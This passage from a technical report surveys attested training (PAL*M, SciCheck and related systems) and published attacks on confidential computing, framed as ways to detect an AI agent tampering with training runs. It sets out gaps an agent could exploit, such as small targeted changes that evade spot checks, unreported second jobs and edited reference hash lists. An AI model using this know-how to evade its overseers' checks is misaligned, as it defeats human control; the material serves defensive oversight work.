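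*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. It uses Intel SGX, an older technology that puts a single program, rather than a whole virtual machine, in an enclave. The program hashes the training data, the settings and the description of the model's architecture, trains the model, and hashes the result. The hardware then signs these hashes together, and Duddu and colleagues call the signed hashes a proof of training.

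Laminator hashes each file while copying it into the enclave's memory, so the training code uses exactly the bytes that were hashed. The extra work added at most 0.32% to training time. But SGX works only on CPUs, which are very slow at training. The slowest job, training a 2-million-weight model to classify film reviews, took about 59 hours.

### What PAL\*M hashes

In January 2026, several of the same researchers extended the idea to language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe the new system in *PAL\*M*. It runs the training job in a TDX virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, and hashes these items:

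| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The model's architecture | The existing weights, and the adapter if there is one |
| Data | The training dataset | The fine-tuning dataset |
| Text conversion | The tokenizer | The tokenizer |
| Settings | The training configuration | The configuration and the type of change |
| Result | The trained weights | The changed weights |

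Both reports also include the GPU's attestation report. The training code has no row in the table because it is part of the virtual machine's image, which the verifier checks through the TDX measurements. Chantasantitam and colleagues treat the image as a single measurement, but on a real TDX machine the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware. The operator therefore has to make sure the run-time registers cover the training code.

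### How the hashes get into the quote

A PAL\*M run goes like this:

1. Somebody requests the run, naming the operation and the inputs and supplying a challenge that will identify this request. The host saves the inputs to disk.
2. The virtual machine reads the inputs into its protected memory and hashes them there.
3. It trains the model, using the CPU and the GPU.
4. It hashes the trained weights.
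5. It puts the name of the operation, the challenge, the input hashes and the output hashes into the report's 64-byte REPORTDATA field.
6. The TDX Module and the Quoting Enclave turn the report into a signed quote in the usual way.

The field is too small for a long list, so the hashes presumably go in as one combined hash, with the full list sent separately.

A customer or regulator may check the quote long after the run, so the verifier can't supply a fresh nonce as the challenge. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp.

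PAL\*M hashes the dataset only after it reaches protected memory, so if an agent that controls the host alters the dataset on disk, the quote will contain the hash of the altered version. As with anything in REPORTDATA, a verifier can trust the hashes only if the quote also shows the approved virtual machine and nobody has tampered with its software since launch. PAL\*M's threat model assumes the attacker controls the host, the disk and the network, but doesn't have administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

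### Hashing data in any order

If a dataset fits in the virtual machine's memory, PAL\*M can load it, hash it once and train on that copy. Many datasets are too big for this. The Pile, a text dataset, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, and the test machine had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software therefore usually leaves the data on disk and reads each record when it needs it, which is called memory mapping. The host controls the disk and could change a record after the whole file was checked, so PAL\*M has to hash each record as it arrives.

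Training software also reads the records in random order. An ordinary running hash, like the one in a TPM register, gives a different result for each order, so it would never match a reference value. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but an item can appear more than once. For a multiset M,

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here b is an item, M_b is the number of times it appears, and h turns each item into a number. The symbol ∏ means that the computer multiplies the results together. After each multiplication, it keeps only the remainder from dividing by a large prime, which stops the product from growing too large. The general definition allows a power of a prime, but PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order in which the computer reads the items doesn't affect the result.

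That creates a weakness, because the host could answer a request for one record with another without changing the product. The order of the training data can affect the resulting model, so PAL\*M joins each record to its index (its position in the dataset) before hashing it.

Suppose the dataset has three records, "cat", "dog" and "fish", the prime is only 101, and the hash function gives these made-up values:

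h(cat ‖ 1) = 7, h(dog ‖ 2) = 12, h(fish ‖ 3) = 20

- **Honest run, order 1, 2, 3.** The product is 7 × 12 × 20 = 1,680, which leaves a remainder of 64.
- **Honest run, order 3, 1, 2.** The product is 20 × 7 × 12 = 1,680, and the remainder is again 64.
- **The host swaps two records.** The software asks for record 2 and gets "fish", then asks for record 3 and gets "dog". It hashes what it received with the index it asked for. If h(fish ‖ 2) = 33 and h(dog ‖ 3) = 5, the product is 7 × 33 × 5 = 1,155 and the remainder is 44, which doesn't match.
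- **The host repeats a record.** The software asks for record 2 and gets "cat" again. If h(cat ‖ 2) = 50, the product is 7 × 50 × 20 = 7,000 and the remainder is 31.

With a prime of 101, a wrong dataset would match by chance about once in a hundred tries, but a 2,048-bit prime makes a chance match too unlikely to matter in practice.

The method requires the software to read every record exactly once. A run that skips a bad batch or repeats part of the data would therefore fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for partial reads. It can prove that a single record belongs to the dataset, but it requires more work per record.

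### What PAL\*M costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on one H100. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and fine-tuned three newer models with up to 8 billion weights. The percentages below show the share of total time spent on PAL\*M's extra work, excluding the time added by confidential computing itself.

| Operation | Data in memory | Data on disk |
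|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models of 4–8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing the same models on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 38% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 42.5% |

The paper's summary gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but two results in the paper are slightly higher, at 11.2% for one of the multiple-choice tests and 11.4% for a chat session.

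The 42.5% is a share of total time, so it understates the delay. The job took 577 minutes instead of 332, which is 74% longer. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the software does with it. That adds a lot to calculating a statistic, which takes only about 4 milliseconds per record, but little to fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model, which takes 311 milliseconds per record. A developer also has to prepare a dataset only once, and can then use it for many runs. A multiset hash built on elliptic curves, a different branch of cryptography, cut the hashing time by 47%. The simple version tested can leak information about the data through its timing, so it suits only public datasets.

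For training, then, the cost of the hashing is no real objection to PAL\*M.

### What the formal check proved

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat a sequence of messages. They modelled four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and outputs public or private. They assumed an attacker who could read and alter anything that passed through the host, the disk or the network.

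Tamarin confirmed that the attacker couldn't learn the signing keys or get a verifier to accept a forged quote. It also confirmed that the hashes in an accepted quote match the inputs the virtual machine loaded and the output it computed from them. For data on disk, the proof relies on one step that the researchers had to prove by hand.

This is good evidence that the design is sound, but it doesn't cover the Python implementation. The model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit. It represents training as an abstract function, so it can't show whether the training code does what its developers intended.

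The threat model excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. It also excludes side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that can reveal secret data. Excluding side channels is the more serious gap for an agent, because some side-channel attacks need only software. Anyone who obtained an attestation key could sign a report for a run that never happened.

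### Joining the reports of several stages

Developers rarely make a model in one step. They clean the data, train the model, fine-tune it, and often quantise it before release. PAL\*M can produce a report for each stage, and a verifier can join the reports because the output hash of one stage should equal an input hash of the next:

| Stage | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Raw dataset A | Prepared dataset B |
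| Training | Dataset B | Model C |
| Fine-tuning | Model C and dataset D | Model E |
| Quantising | Model E | Model F |

If an agent replaces dataset B after the first stage, its hash in the training report won't match the one in the preparation report, which breaks the chain. The verifier needs approved values for A and D, the code and the settings, but not for B, C or E. The hash of F then becomes the reference value for the servers that run the model.

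This also helps with quantised models, which no longer match the original publisher's hashes. The verifier can see that approved software made F from E, and doesn't have to trust whoever converted it. Quantising an 8-billion-weight model took under 14 minutes, including about half a minute of hashing. Attested test results can also be added to the chain.

A dataset's publisher may supply an ordinary hash, which can't be compared directly with the multiset hash in the training report. PAL\*M can produce a separate report showing that both hashes came from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, the collection of books used to train GPT-2 in the tests. At that rate, the full collection would take more than nine hours, but this would only need to be done once.

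### Signed training records without an enclave

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains models for its users and signs a record of each job, called an AI bill of materials. The record includes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the trained model, along with the training settings and a description of the software environment. In the paper's tests, the platform detected every unauthorised change to these files and slowed training negligibly.

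The platform doesn't use enclaves. Users can upload files and choose settings, but they can't run their own code or log in to the machines. A fixed program does the training, hashing and signing. The platform is therefore the root of trust, and anyone who administers it could sign a false record.

AIBoMGen could work well if the agent can only submit jobs, because the agent then cannot interfere with the record of what it submitted, but the signature proves very little if the agent helps run the platform.

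This approach makes the platform less flexible. It is a proof of concept that supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. Engineers who develop large models, and the agents that help them, constantly change their training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding enclaves later so that users could run a wider range of code.

Two related systems use hardware. Atlas uses TDX to record the stages of a model's development, but according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, it doesn't cover the GPU's calculations. AICert uses a TPM to link a model's settings and data to its final weights, but it supports only fine-tuning in one predefined software package.

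### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Another way to check a training run is to repeat part of it on a different machine. This is especially useful if an agent administers the training servers, because the verifier doesn't have to trust anything those servers report about themselves.

Repeating the whole run to check it would take as much compute as the original, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules for large training runs, calls unworkable. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed repeating only some of the steps. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training steps in each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with its ending checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021)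 developed this into a way to prove who trained a model. Later researchers showed that a cheat could forge records that passed the original check.

SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a recent version. The trainer has to commit to its checkpoints by publishing a hash of them before anyone chooses which segments to check. The choice must also be unpredictable, since an agent that knew which segments would be checked could safely tamper with the rest.

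The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run is false. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments at random, then

chance of escaping ≤ (1 − s)^k

If one-tenth of a training run is false, 10 checks fail to detect it up to 35% of the time. The verifier needs 29 checks to catch 95% of such runs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three small types of model with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. SciCheck rejected every run in which they corrupted the training labels or reversed part of the weight updates. These changes affected every segment, so checking any segment would reveal them. When they fabricated a tenth of each run, 31–49% of runs passed the repeated-segment check, depending on the model type. SciCheck also compares statistics from the run with those from an honest one, but this didn't help detect the fabricated runs, which reused genuine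 statistics.

The formula gives a much lower chance of detecting an agent that makes one small, targeted change. If only one segment is false, the verifier has to choose that segment to find it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the chance of this was between 1.5% and 12%. In a run with 1,000 segments, 10 checks would have a 1% chance of finding the false segment, and a 95% chance would require 950 checks. Random checks therefore work well for detecting a developer who skipped much of the training, but poorly for detecting an agent that briefly used different data.

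The comparison must also show that the segments form one continuous run. SciCheck doesn't yet require this, so a trainer could present checkpoints from one run and deliver the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues propose checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the final segment ends at the delivered model.

### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing checkpoints is harder than comparing files because two machines that run the same training correctly can get different results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in two different orders gives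 slightly different sums, and the difference remains even after rounding the sums from 32 bits to 16.

Different types of GPU split up large calculations differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. When Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of GPU, the resulting models diverged, even with the same software and random seed and with settings meant to make results repeatable.

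Verifiers usually deal with this by accepting small differences. *Proof-of-Learning* found that the difference was negligible if the verifier repeated one step at a time, but the trainer then has to save the weights after every step. Over longer segments the differences grow, so the verifier has to allow a larger margin. SciCheck sets its margin as a share of the distance the weights moved during the segment. For its image classifiers the margin ranged from 5% to 84%, and the upper end leaves a lot of room for tampering. In one test, a partly fabricated segment passed because its error was 58%, below the 65% margin.

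Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the differences instead. Both machines calculate with 64-bit numbers and regularly round to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally a number is so close to the boundary between two rounded values that one machine rounds up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

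This produced identical weights on all three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor can therefore compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search through the checkpoints finds where the two runs first diverged. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about 10 comparisons.

Repeating a training run exactly provides the reference value that the run otherwise lacks, and would reveal even a single altered batch. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, and both machines have to use slower, high-precision arithmetic. This could be worthwhile for a short fine-tuning job on an important model, though it seems very unlikely to be worthwhile for a large model's main training run.

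Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or relying on trusted hardware. These are still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to train an older image model on one batch of 16 inputs.

### The distance to a frontier run

None of these methods has been demonstrated at close to the scale of the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs for months. PAL\*M's GPT-2 run used one GPU for about seven hours and covered about 572,000 stretches of text, or about 0.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

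The hashing would probably scale to large datasets. At PAL\*M's speed, one processor core would take about 276 days to hash 10 trillion tokens, but 1,000 servers sharing the work would finish in less than seven hours. The work can be split this way because the multiset hash lets each server hash its own part of the data and the verifier multiply the results together.

Proving what thousands of machines did together is much harder. In a distributed run, the servers exchange proposed weight changes, so one compromised server can affect the whole model even if every other server used the right data and reported it accurately. The verifier would need evidence from every server, and evidence that the servers exchanged data only with one another. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this to future work.

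In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA's confidential computing supported only a single server. NVIDIA's latest platform protects a whole rack, but a large run needs many racks, and nobody seems to have published a test of attested training across even one rack.

PAL\*M produces its report after the operation finishes, so in a run lasting months, a verifier would discover an altered dataset only at the end, and a crash would leave no report at all. The obvious solution is to issue a report at each checkpoint and link them in a chain, but PAL\*M's tests didn't include this. Reinforcement learning raises another problem, because the model learns from attempts it makes during the run, and nobody can approve a hash of that data beforehand. A verifier could still check the tasks, the scoring code and the settings.

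*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's large AI projects. It lists both security features in AI chips and partial repetition of training among the approaches that still need research before anyone could rely on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms.

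Both reviews give a lot of weight to agreements between states, where the suspected cheat may own the data centre and can open the machines. A company checking its own agents has an easier task, because it owns the hardware and controls who touches it. It doesn't need a method that would satisfy a rival government, and could already use measured boot and file measurement to check that every training server started the approved software and opened the approved script. That would catch some crude changes, but it wouldn't prove that those servers produced a particular set of weights.

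### An altered training job

For a job on one server, attestation can reveal this kind of tampering, and researchers have shown that it works on real hardware. For a frontier run, nobody has yet demonstrated it. In both cases, the result depends on what the agent changes:

| What the agent changes | Would a PAL\*M-style report reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The dataset or the settings | Yes, if people approved their hashes before the run |
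| The training code, before the virtual machine starts | Yes, if the measurements cover that code |
| The code or weights in memory during the run | No, if the agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine; repeating the affected segment might |
| Nothing in the approved job, but it runs a second job elsewhere | No, because the second job has no report |

The last row matters because an enclave can't stop anyone from training a model outside it. Petrie and Aarne note that this type of software can show how someone used the hardware but doesn't prevent them from using other software. The organisation therefore has to refuse to deploy any model that lacks a complete chain of reports. The agent's second job then achieves little unless the agent can also get around that rule.

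For a report to match, people must also decide on the code, data and settings in advance. This is reasonable for a final training run but much less so for everyday research, where engineers and agents may change the code many times a day. For an agent like doubleAI's, which rewrites the training process while it runs, the organisation could instead attest the program that limits what the agent may change, and keep a signed record of what the agent did, which someone would still have to review. Attestation would also miss any poisoned examples already in the approved dataset, because every hash would still match.

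## Published breaks of attestation

PAL\*M's security proof assumes that nobody can steal the signing key or interfere with protected memory. Measured boot and ordinary enclave attestation depend on similar assumptions, which researchers have repeatedly shown can fail on commercial servers.

Some published attacks only leak data, while others change a protected virtual machine's memory or produce a false attestation report that passes every check a verifier normally makes. A false report is arguably worse than no report, because it gives the operator a reason to stop looking for tampering.

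### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

Several of the attacks work because TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX encrypt memory to keep its contents secret but don't ensure that those contents are current, a property called freshness.

Suppose a protected program stores the number 5 in memory and later replaces it with 7. If the second write never arrives, the encrypted 5 is still there. The processor later decrypts it without any error and cannot detect that the value should be 7. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

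Intel's original SGX for PCs protected against replayed data but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that Intel gave up this protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte.

The encryption on these servers is also deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. Somebody who can watch these bytes can see when a value changes or repeats. Wilke showed in a dissertation that this can reveal information about the data.

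### Attacks that need physical access

Three attacks from 2025 and one from 2026 require somebody to attach hardware to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. An agent can't do that without a person's help.

WireTap extracted an attestation signing key from an Intel SGX server with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by some of the same researchers, did something similar on servers with DDR5, the current type, and also broke TDX. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000.

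Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and AMD's Zen 5 processors. On Intel, they extracted the key that certifies a machine's report-signing keys, even though the machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports with any contents for software running without protection. On AMD, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which exposed secrets but did not forge a report.

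Chuang and colleagues also used the stolen Intel key to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without breaking into the GPU or taking its key. With a forged CPU report, they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications without enclave protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A verifier would receive two validly signed reports, but neither would be evidence about the GPU running the model.

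The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM bypassed the latest memory defences on Intel and AMD cloud processors. AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that an attacker with privileged software access and physical access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of confidential virtual machines, but it doesn't plan a fix.

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, is cheaper than TEE.fail. The parts for each device cost $159, excluding assembly and development costs. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and control of its hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that prepares a machine before its operating system starts. After the visit, the attacker carries out the rest of the attack in software.

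DDRop affects TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR5. The most serious results are for TDX, which has two memory-protection modes:

- In the default mode, the researchers could switch somebody else's confidential virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status stayed the same.
- In both modes, they could give a virtual machine of their own the launch measurement of a trusted one. Its reports then passed attestation.

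The second result especially weakens tamper detection, because the launch measurement is normally the most reliable part of a TDX report. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it.

### Attacks from the host's software and firmware

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that customers wouldn't have to trust the hypervisor or the BIOS. An attack that needs only control of the hypervisor or BIOS therefore defeats a protection AMD promises, and it requires no physical access to the server. These attacks matter more than physical ones to an operator worried about an agent that controls the host.

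RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior, all from researchers at ETH Zurich, each corrupt SEV-SNP's table of page ownership. The hypervisor can then get into confidential virtual machines, and the attestation reports become unreliable.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on every AMD processor generation that supported SEV-SNP at the time. The researchers forged attestation values and could read and change protected memory, with a 100% success rate. The attacker must control the hypervisor. Microsoft said it was working on a fix for affected Azure servers, and the server maker Supermicro told customers they would need a BIOS update.

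*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS but has no physical access. The researchers forged attestation reports and gained full access to a victim's memory. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD had fixes for its server chips by mid-December, four months before it disclosed the flaw.

Mior became public in November 2026 and needs the same two kinds of control. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two laboratory tests. In one, the researchers read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they ran a malicious virtual machine whose reports contained the measurement of a harmless one. AMD's security processor had signed those reports, so checking the signature wouldn't have exposed the malicious machine. Both attacks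 worked even when ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD protection, was switched on.

| Attack | Hardware | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Most by October 2025; two embedded series planned for November 2025 |
| Fabricked | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, and embedded versions | Server chips between 26 November and 15 December 2025; embedded chips from January 2026, the last with a target of April |
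| Mior | Tested on one EPYC 9135 (Zen 5); Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026; embedded chips later |

The dates show when AMD released or planned to release each fix to server makers. A server gets the fix later, once its manufacturer has provided the BIOS update to customers and someone has installed it, and for Mior part of that process has barely begun.

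Two related attacks also break SEV-SNP from the host. *Staleus* (2026) gives a malicious hypervisor full access to the memory of a virtual machine that has passed attestation. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) breaks the same protection by misusing AMD's security processor. *StackWarp*, from a separate group at the CISPA research centre in Germany (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), breaks the integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines with software alone.

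Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, lets a hypervisor read data that should be secret, and AMD has given it its own identifier, according to *SKYFALL*. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had modified to make this easier. AMD lists microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November. Skyfall doesn't forge reports or change memory, but a leak like this can still weaken protection against tampering if the secret is the key that guards a set of weights.

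### Why most of these attacks are on AMD

Schlüter and colleagues first considered both Intel and AMD, but found Intel's checks infeasible to analyse because they are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes documentation and some source code, and this openness accounts for at least part of the difference in published breaks. We therefore can't conclude that Intel's servers are safe from a malicious host.

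Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Some of the disclosed vulnerabilities had no fix yet.

### Attacks on the boot process and the TPM

Attackers have also broken the protections that apply before an operating system starts. The best-known case is BlackLotus, Windows malware that criminals were selling by 2022. In 2023, the security company ESET confirmed that BlackLotus could bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. The malware needed administrator rights and exploited old boot software that Microsoft had replaced with a fixed version but not yet revoked. Microsoft later began revoking the old versions in stages so that legitimate machines would still boot.

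BlackLotus bypassed secure boot but didn't give attackers a way to rewrite a TPM's registers, so a verifier that compared boot loader hashes could still have found a mismatch.

Two flaws in AMD's TPM software are more troubling for measured boot. *AMD schließt kritische TPM-Lücken in etlichen Ryzen-CPUs* (Schräer, 2026) reports that they could let a local attacker with elevated rights forge TPM attestation or the keys behind it. The flaws affect many Ryzen processors, from the 3000 series to current models, and score 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. AMD disclosed them in August 2026, several weeks after sending fixes to motherboard makers.

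On an unpatched Ryzen machine, administrator rights may be enough to fake a TPM's report. Ryzen chips are mostly for PCs rather than AI servers, but one of the two flaws was in the reference code for TPM 2.0, so other manufacturers' products may have the same flaw.

### Attacks on the connection

A verifier can also receive a genuine report from the wrong machine. This risk arises when a client checks the report while opening an encrypted connection, so that it can send secrets to the machine it checked.

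In TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections, a server normally proves its identity with a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two protocols that replace the certificate with an attestation report: Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, a proposed internet standard. The client then learns which software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to any other server that runs the same software in an enclave.

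Diverting a connection does little harm if the server that receives it is secure, but one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could receive connections meant for all the others. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) says an attacker would need control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine. TEE.fail shows that a hobbyist could extract such a key if they had a suitable server to open.

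Sardar also studied a related problem, the relay attack, in which the client checks one machine's report but exchanges data with another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in protocols, to examine seven ways of tying a report to a connection during its set-up. They found that none of the seven was secure.

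A relay attack requires the private key that the enclave created for the connection. Researchers disagree about how hard that key is to get. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues argue that faulty software or poor random numbers could make a key predictable without physical access. They point to a flaw that made some Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but they don't show that it has exposed any attested connection.

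Several software makers have accepted the finding:

- Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026.
- The authors of the TLS-a proposal withdrew it in July.
- Edgeless Systems published advisories for its product Contrast in July and August.
- Privasys abandoned the vulnerable design in September and now checks the report after the connection is open.

In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable, along with the Meta system behind Private Processing for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

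*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from the confidential computing company Anjuna, accepts the research but objects to headlines saying that the technology's core is broken. Anjuna argues that the flaw lies in how particular protocols use attestation, and that the hardware and the reports are intact. That is correct, so software updates can fix the problem. But even with intact hardware, the flaw can lead a verifier to accept a report about the wrong machine.

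Sardar and colleagues go too far when they use severity scores to call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The main flaw they report scores 7.5, and Fabricked scores 5.9. But TEE.fail and WireTap, which can both expose signing keys, have no score, presumably because the chip makers don't count them as vulnerabilities.

One remedy is for the client to check the server's ordinary identity as well as its report, and both checks must apply to the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a system that links the identity to the report without changes to existing applications or certificates. An operator that checks only its own servers can stop diversion by keeping a list of their keys. The list doesn't stop a relay attack, because the relayed report may come from a machine on it.

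### Do physical attacks count?

AMD declined to fix TEE.fail and Battering RAM because both are physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same view.

The vendors reasonably argue that they designed these chips for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control who gets near the servers. A fix may be impossible on existing hardware. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors through a microcode update, and stronger encryption would have to cover far more memory than the original SGX could protect.

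Researchers argue that customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list as risks technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during shipping, and governments that compel access. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain services that let any machine with a valid report join, wherever it is. The owner of such a machine may profit from cheating and can open the case at leisure.

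AMD has fixed some physical attacks even though its policy places them outside the threat model. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists fixes from 2024 for BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the Battering RAM researchers that needed brief physical access to the memory modules. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack as physical and outside the threat model, but provides fixes as an extra layer of defence. AMD seems to fix physical attacks when it can do so in firmware, and otherwise to cite the threat model.

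Whether the vendors' position is good enough depends on who owns the server. A company that checks its own agents on its own machines can restrict physical access to those machines, so the position is good enough there. It isn't good enough for a developer that sends encrypted weights to customers' servers, as the Weight Custody Manifest allows, because the customers it wants to guard against control physical access to the servers.

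Some services now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it runs. These measures should help, but they require some of the trust in the operator that enclaves were meant to remove.

### What patch levels tell a verifier

Attestation reports include version numbers, often called patch levels, for the processor's security firmware and microcode. A verifier can refuse any machine below a chosen level. On AMD chips, the key that signs the report depends on both a secret in the chip and the patch level, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a report that shows a newer patch level.

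This is the main defence against flaws that a vendor has fixed. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum levels that include the fix for Fabricked: 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004, and 5 for the 9005. Levels can't be compared across product lines, so the verifier needs a separate rule for each.

A single version number may not be enough to show whether a machine has been fixed. For the 7003 series, AMD also specifies a separate flag for the Fabricked fix. AMD's fix for the firmware flaw it disclosed in August 2026 left the boot loader's version number unchanged on that series, so a verifier that compared only that number couldn't tell a fixed machine from a vulnerable one. A bit elsewhere in the platform information shows whether the fix is present. The BadRAM fix had two parts, which AMD released about six weeks apart for one product line, and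 a server needed both.

Vendors also revise their advice. In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that let a local administrator load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. Customers could confirm the fix through the attestation report. AMD did not add Zen 5 to the list of affected products until April, so a verifier still using rules from February would have treated those chips as unaffected.

A high patch level also doesn't rule out flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed yet. A server with the newest firmware was still vulnerable to Fabricked in the months between AMD learning of the flaw and releasing its first fix. Mior is a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it.

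Patch levels are least useful when an attacker has stolen a signing key from an up-to-date machine, as in TEE.fail. The vendor can revoke a key it knows was stolen, but it may have no way to detect the theft.

Even when the number is accurate and current, raising the minimum can lock out honest servers whose manufacturers haven't yet supplied the update. An operator then has to choose between losing capacity and accepting reports from machines with a known flaw. If agents might control those hosts, losing the capacity is safer.

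### Access needed and guarantee lost

| Access needed | Published attacks | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the machine | BlackLotus | Secure boot starts only safe, approved boot software |
| Elevated local rights on an unpatched Ryzen machine | The two AMD TPM flaws | Only the TPM can produce its attestation reports |
| Control of the hypervisor | Skyfall | Protected data stays secret |
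| Control of the hypervisor | RMPocalypse | The host can't read or change protected memory, and reports are truthful |
| Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Fabricked, Mior | The same as for RMPocalypse |
| Physical access and control of the host's software | Battering RAM | Protected memory stays secret and unaltered |
| Physical access and control of the host's software | DDRop | The same, and on TDX the launch measurement is truthful |
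| Physical access and control of the host's software | WireTap, TEE.fail | Intel's signing keys stay in the chip; for TEE.fail, AMD's protected data also stays secret |
| Control of the network and one machine's attestation key | Diversion of attested TLS | The report comes from the machine the client meant to reach |
| Control of the network and the enclave's connection key | Relay attacks on attested TLS | The machine that receives the data is the one in the report |

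## Insiders, approvals and control of the reference values

An agent that can change the list of approved hashes can get past attestation without breaking any hardware. Attestation compares a machine's hashes with that list, so anyone who can edit the list can make a replaced model pass by adding its hash, or make an untouched model fail by removing its hash.

### Proposing, approving and checking

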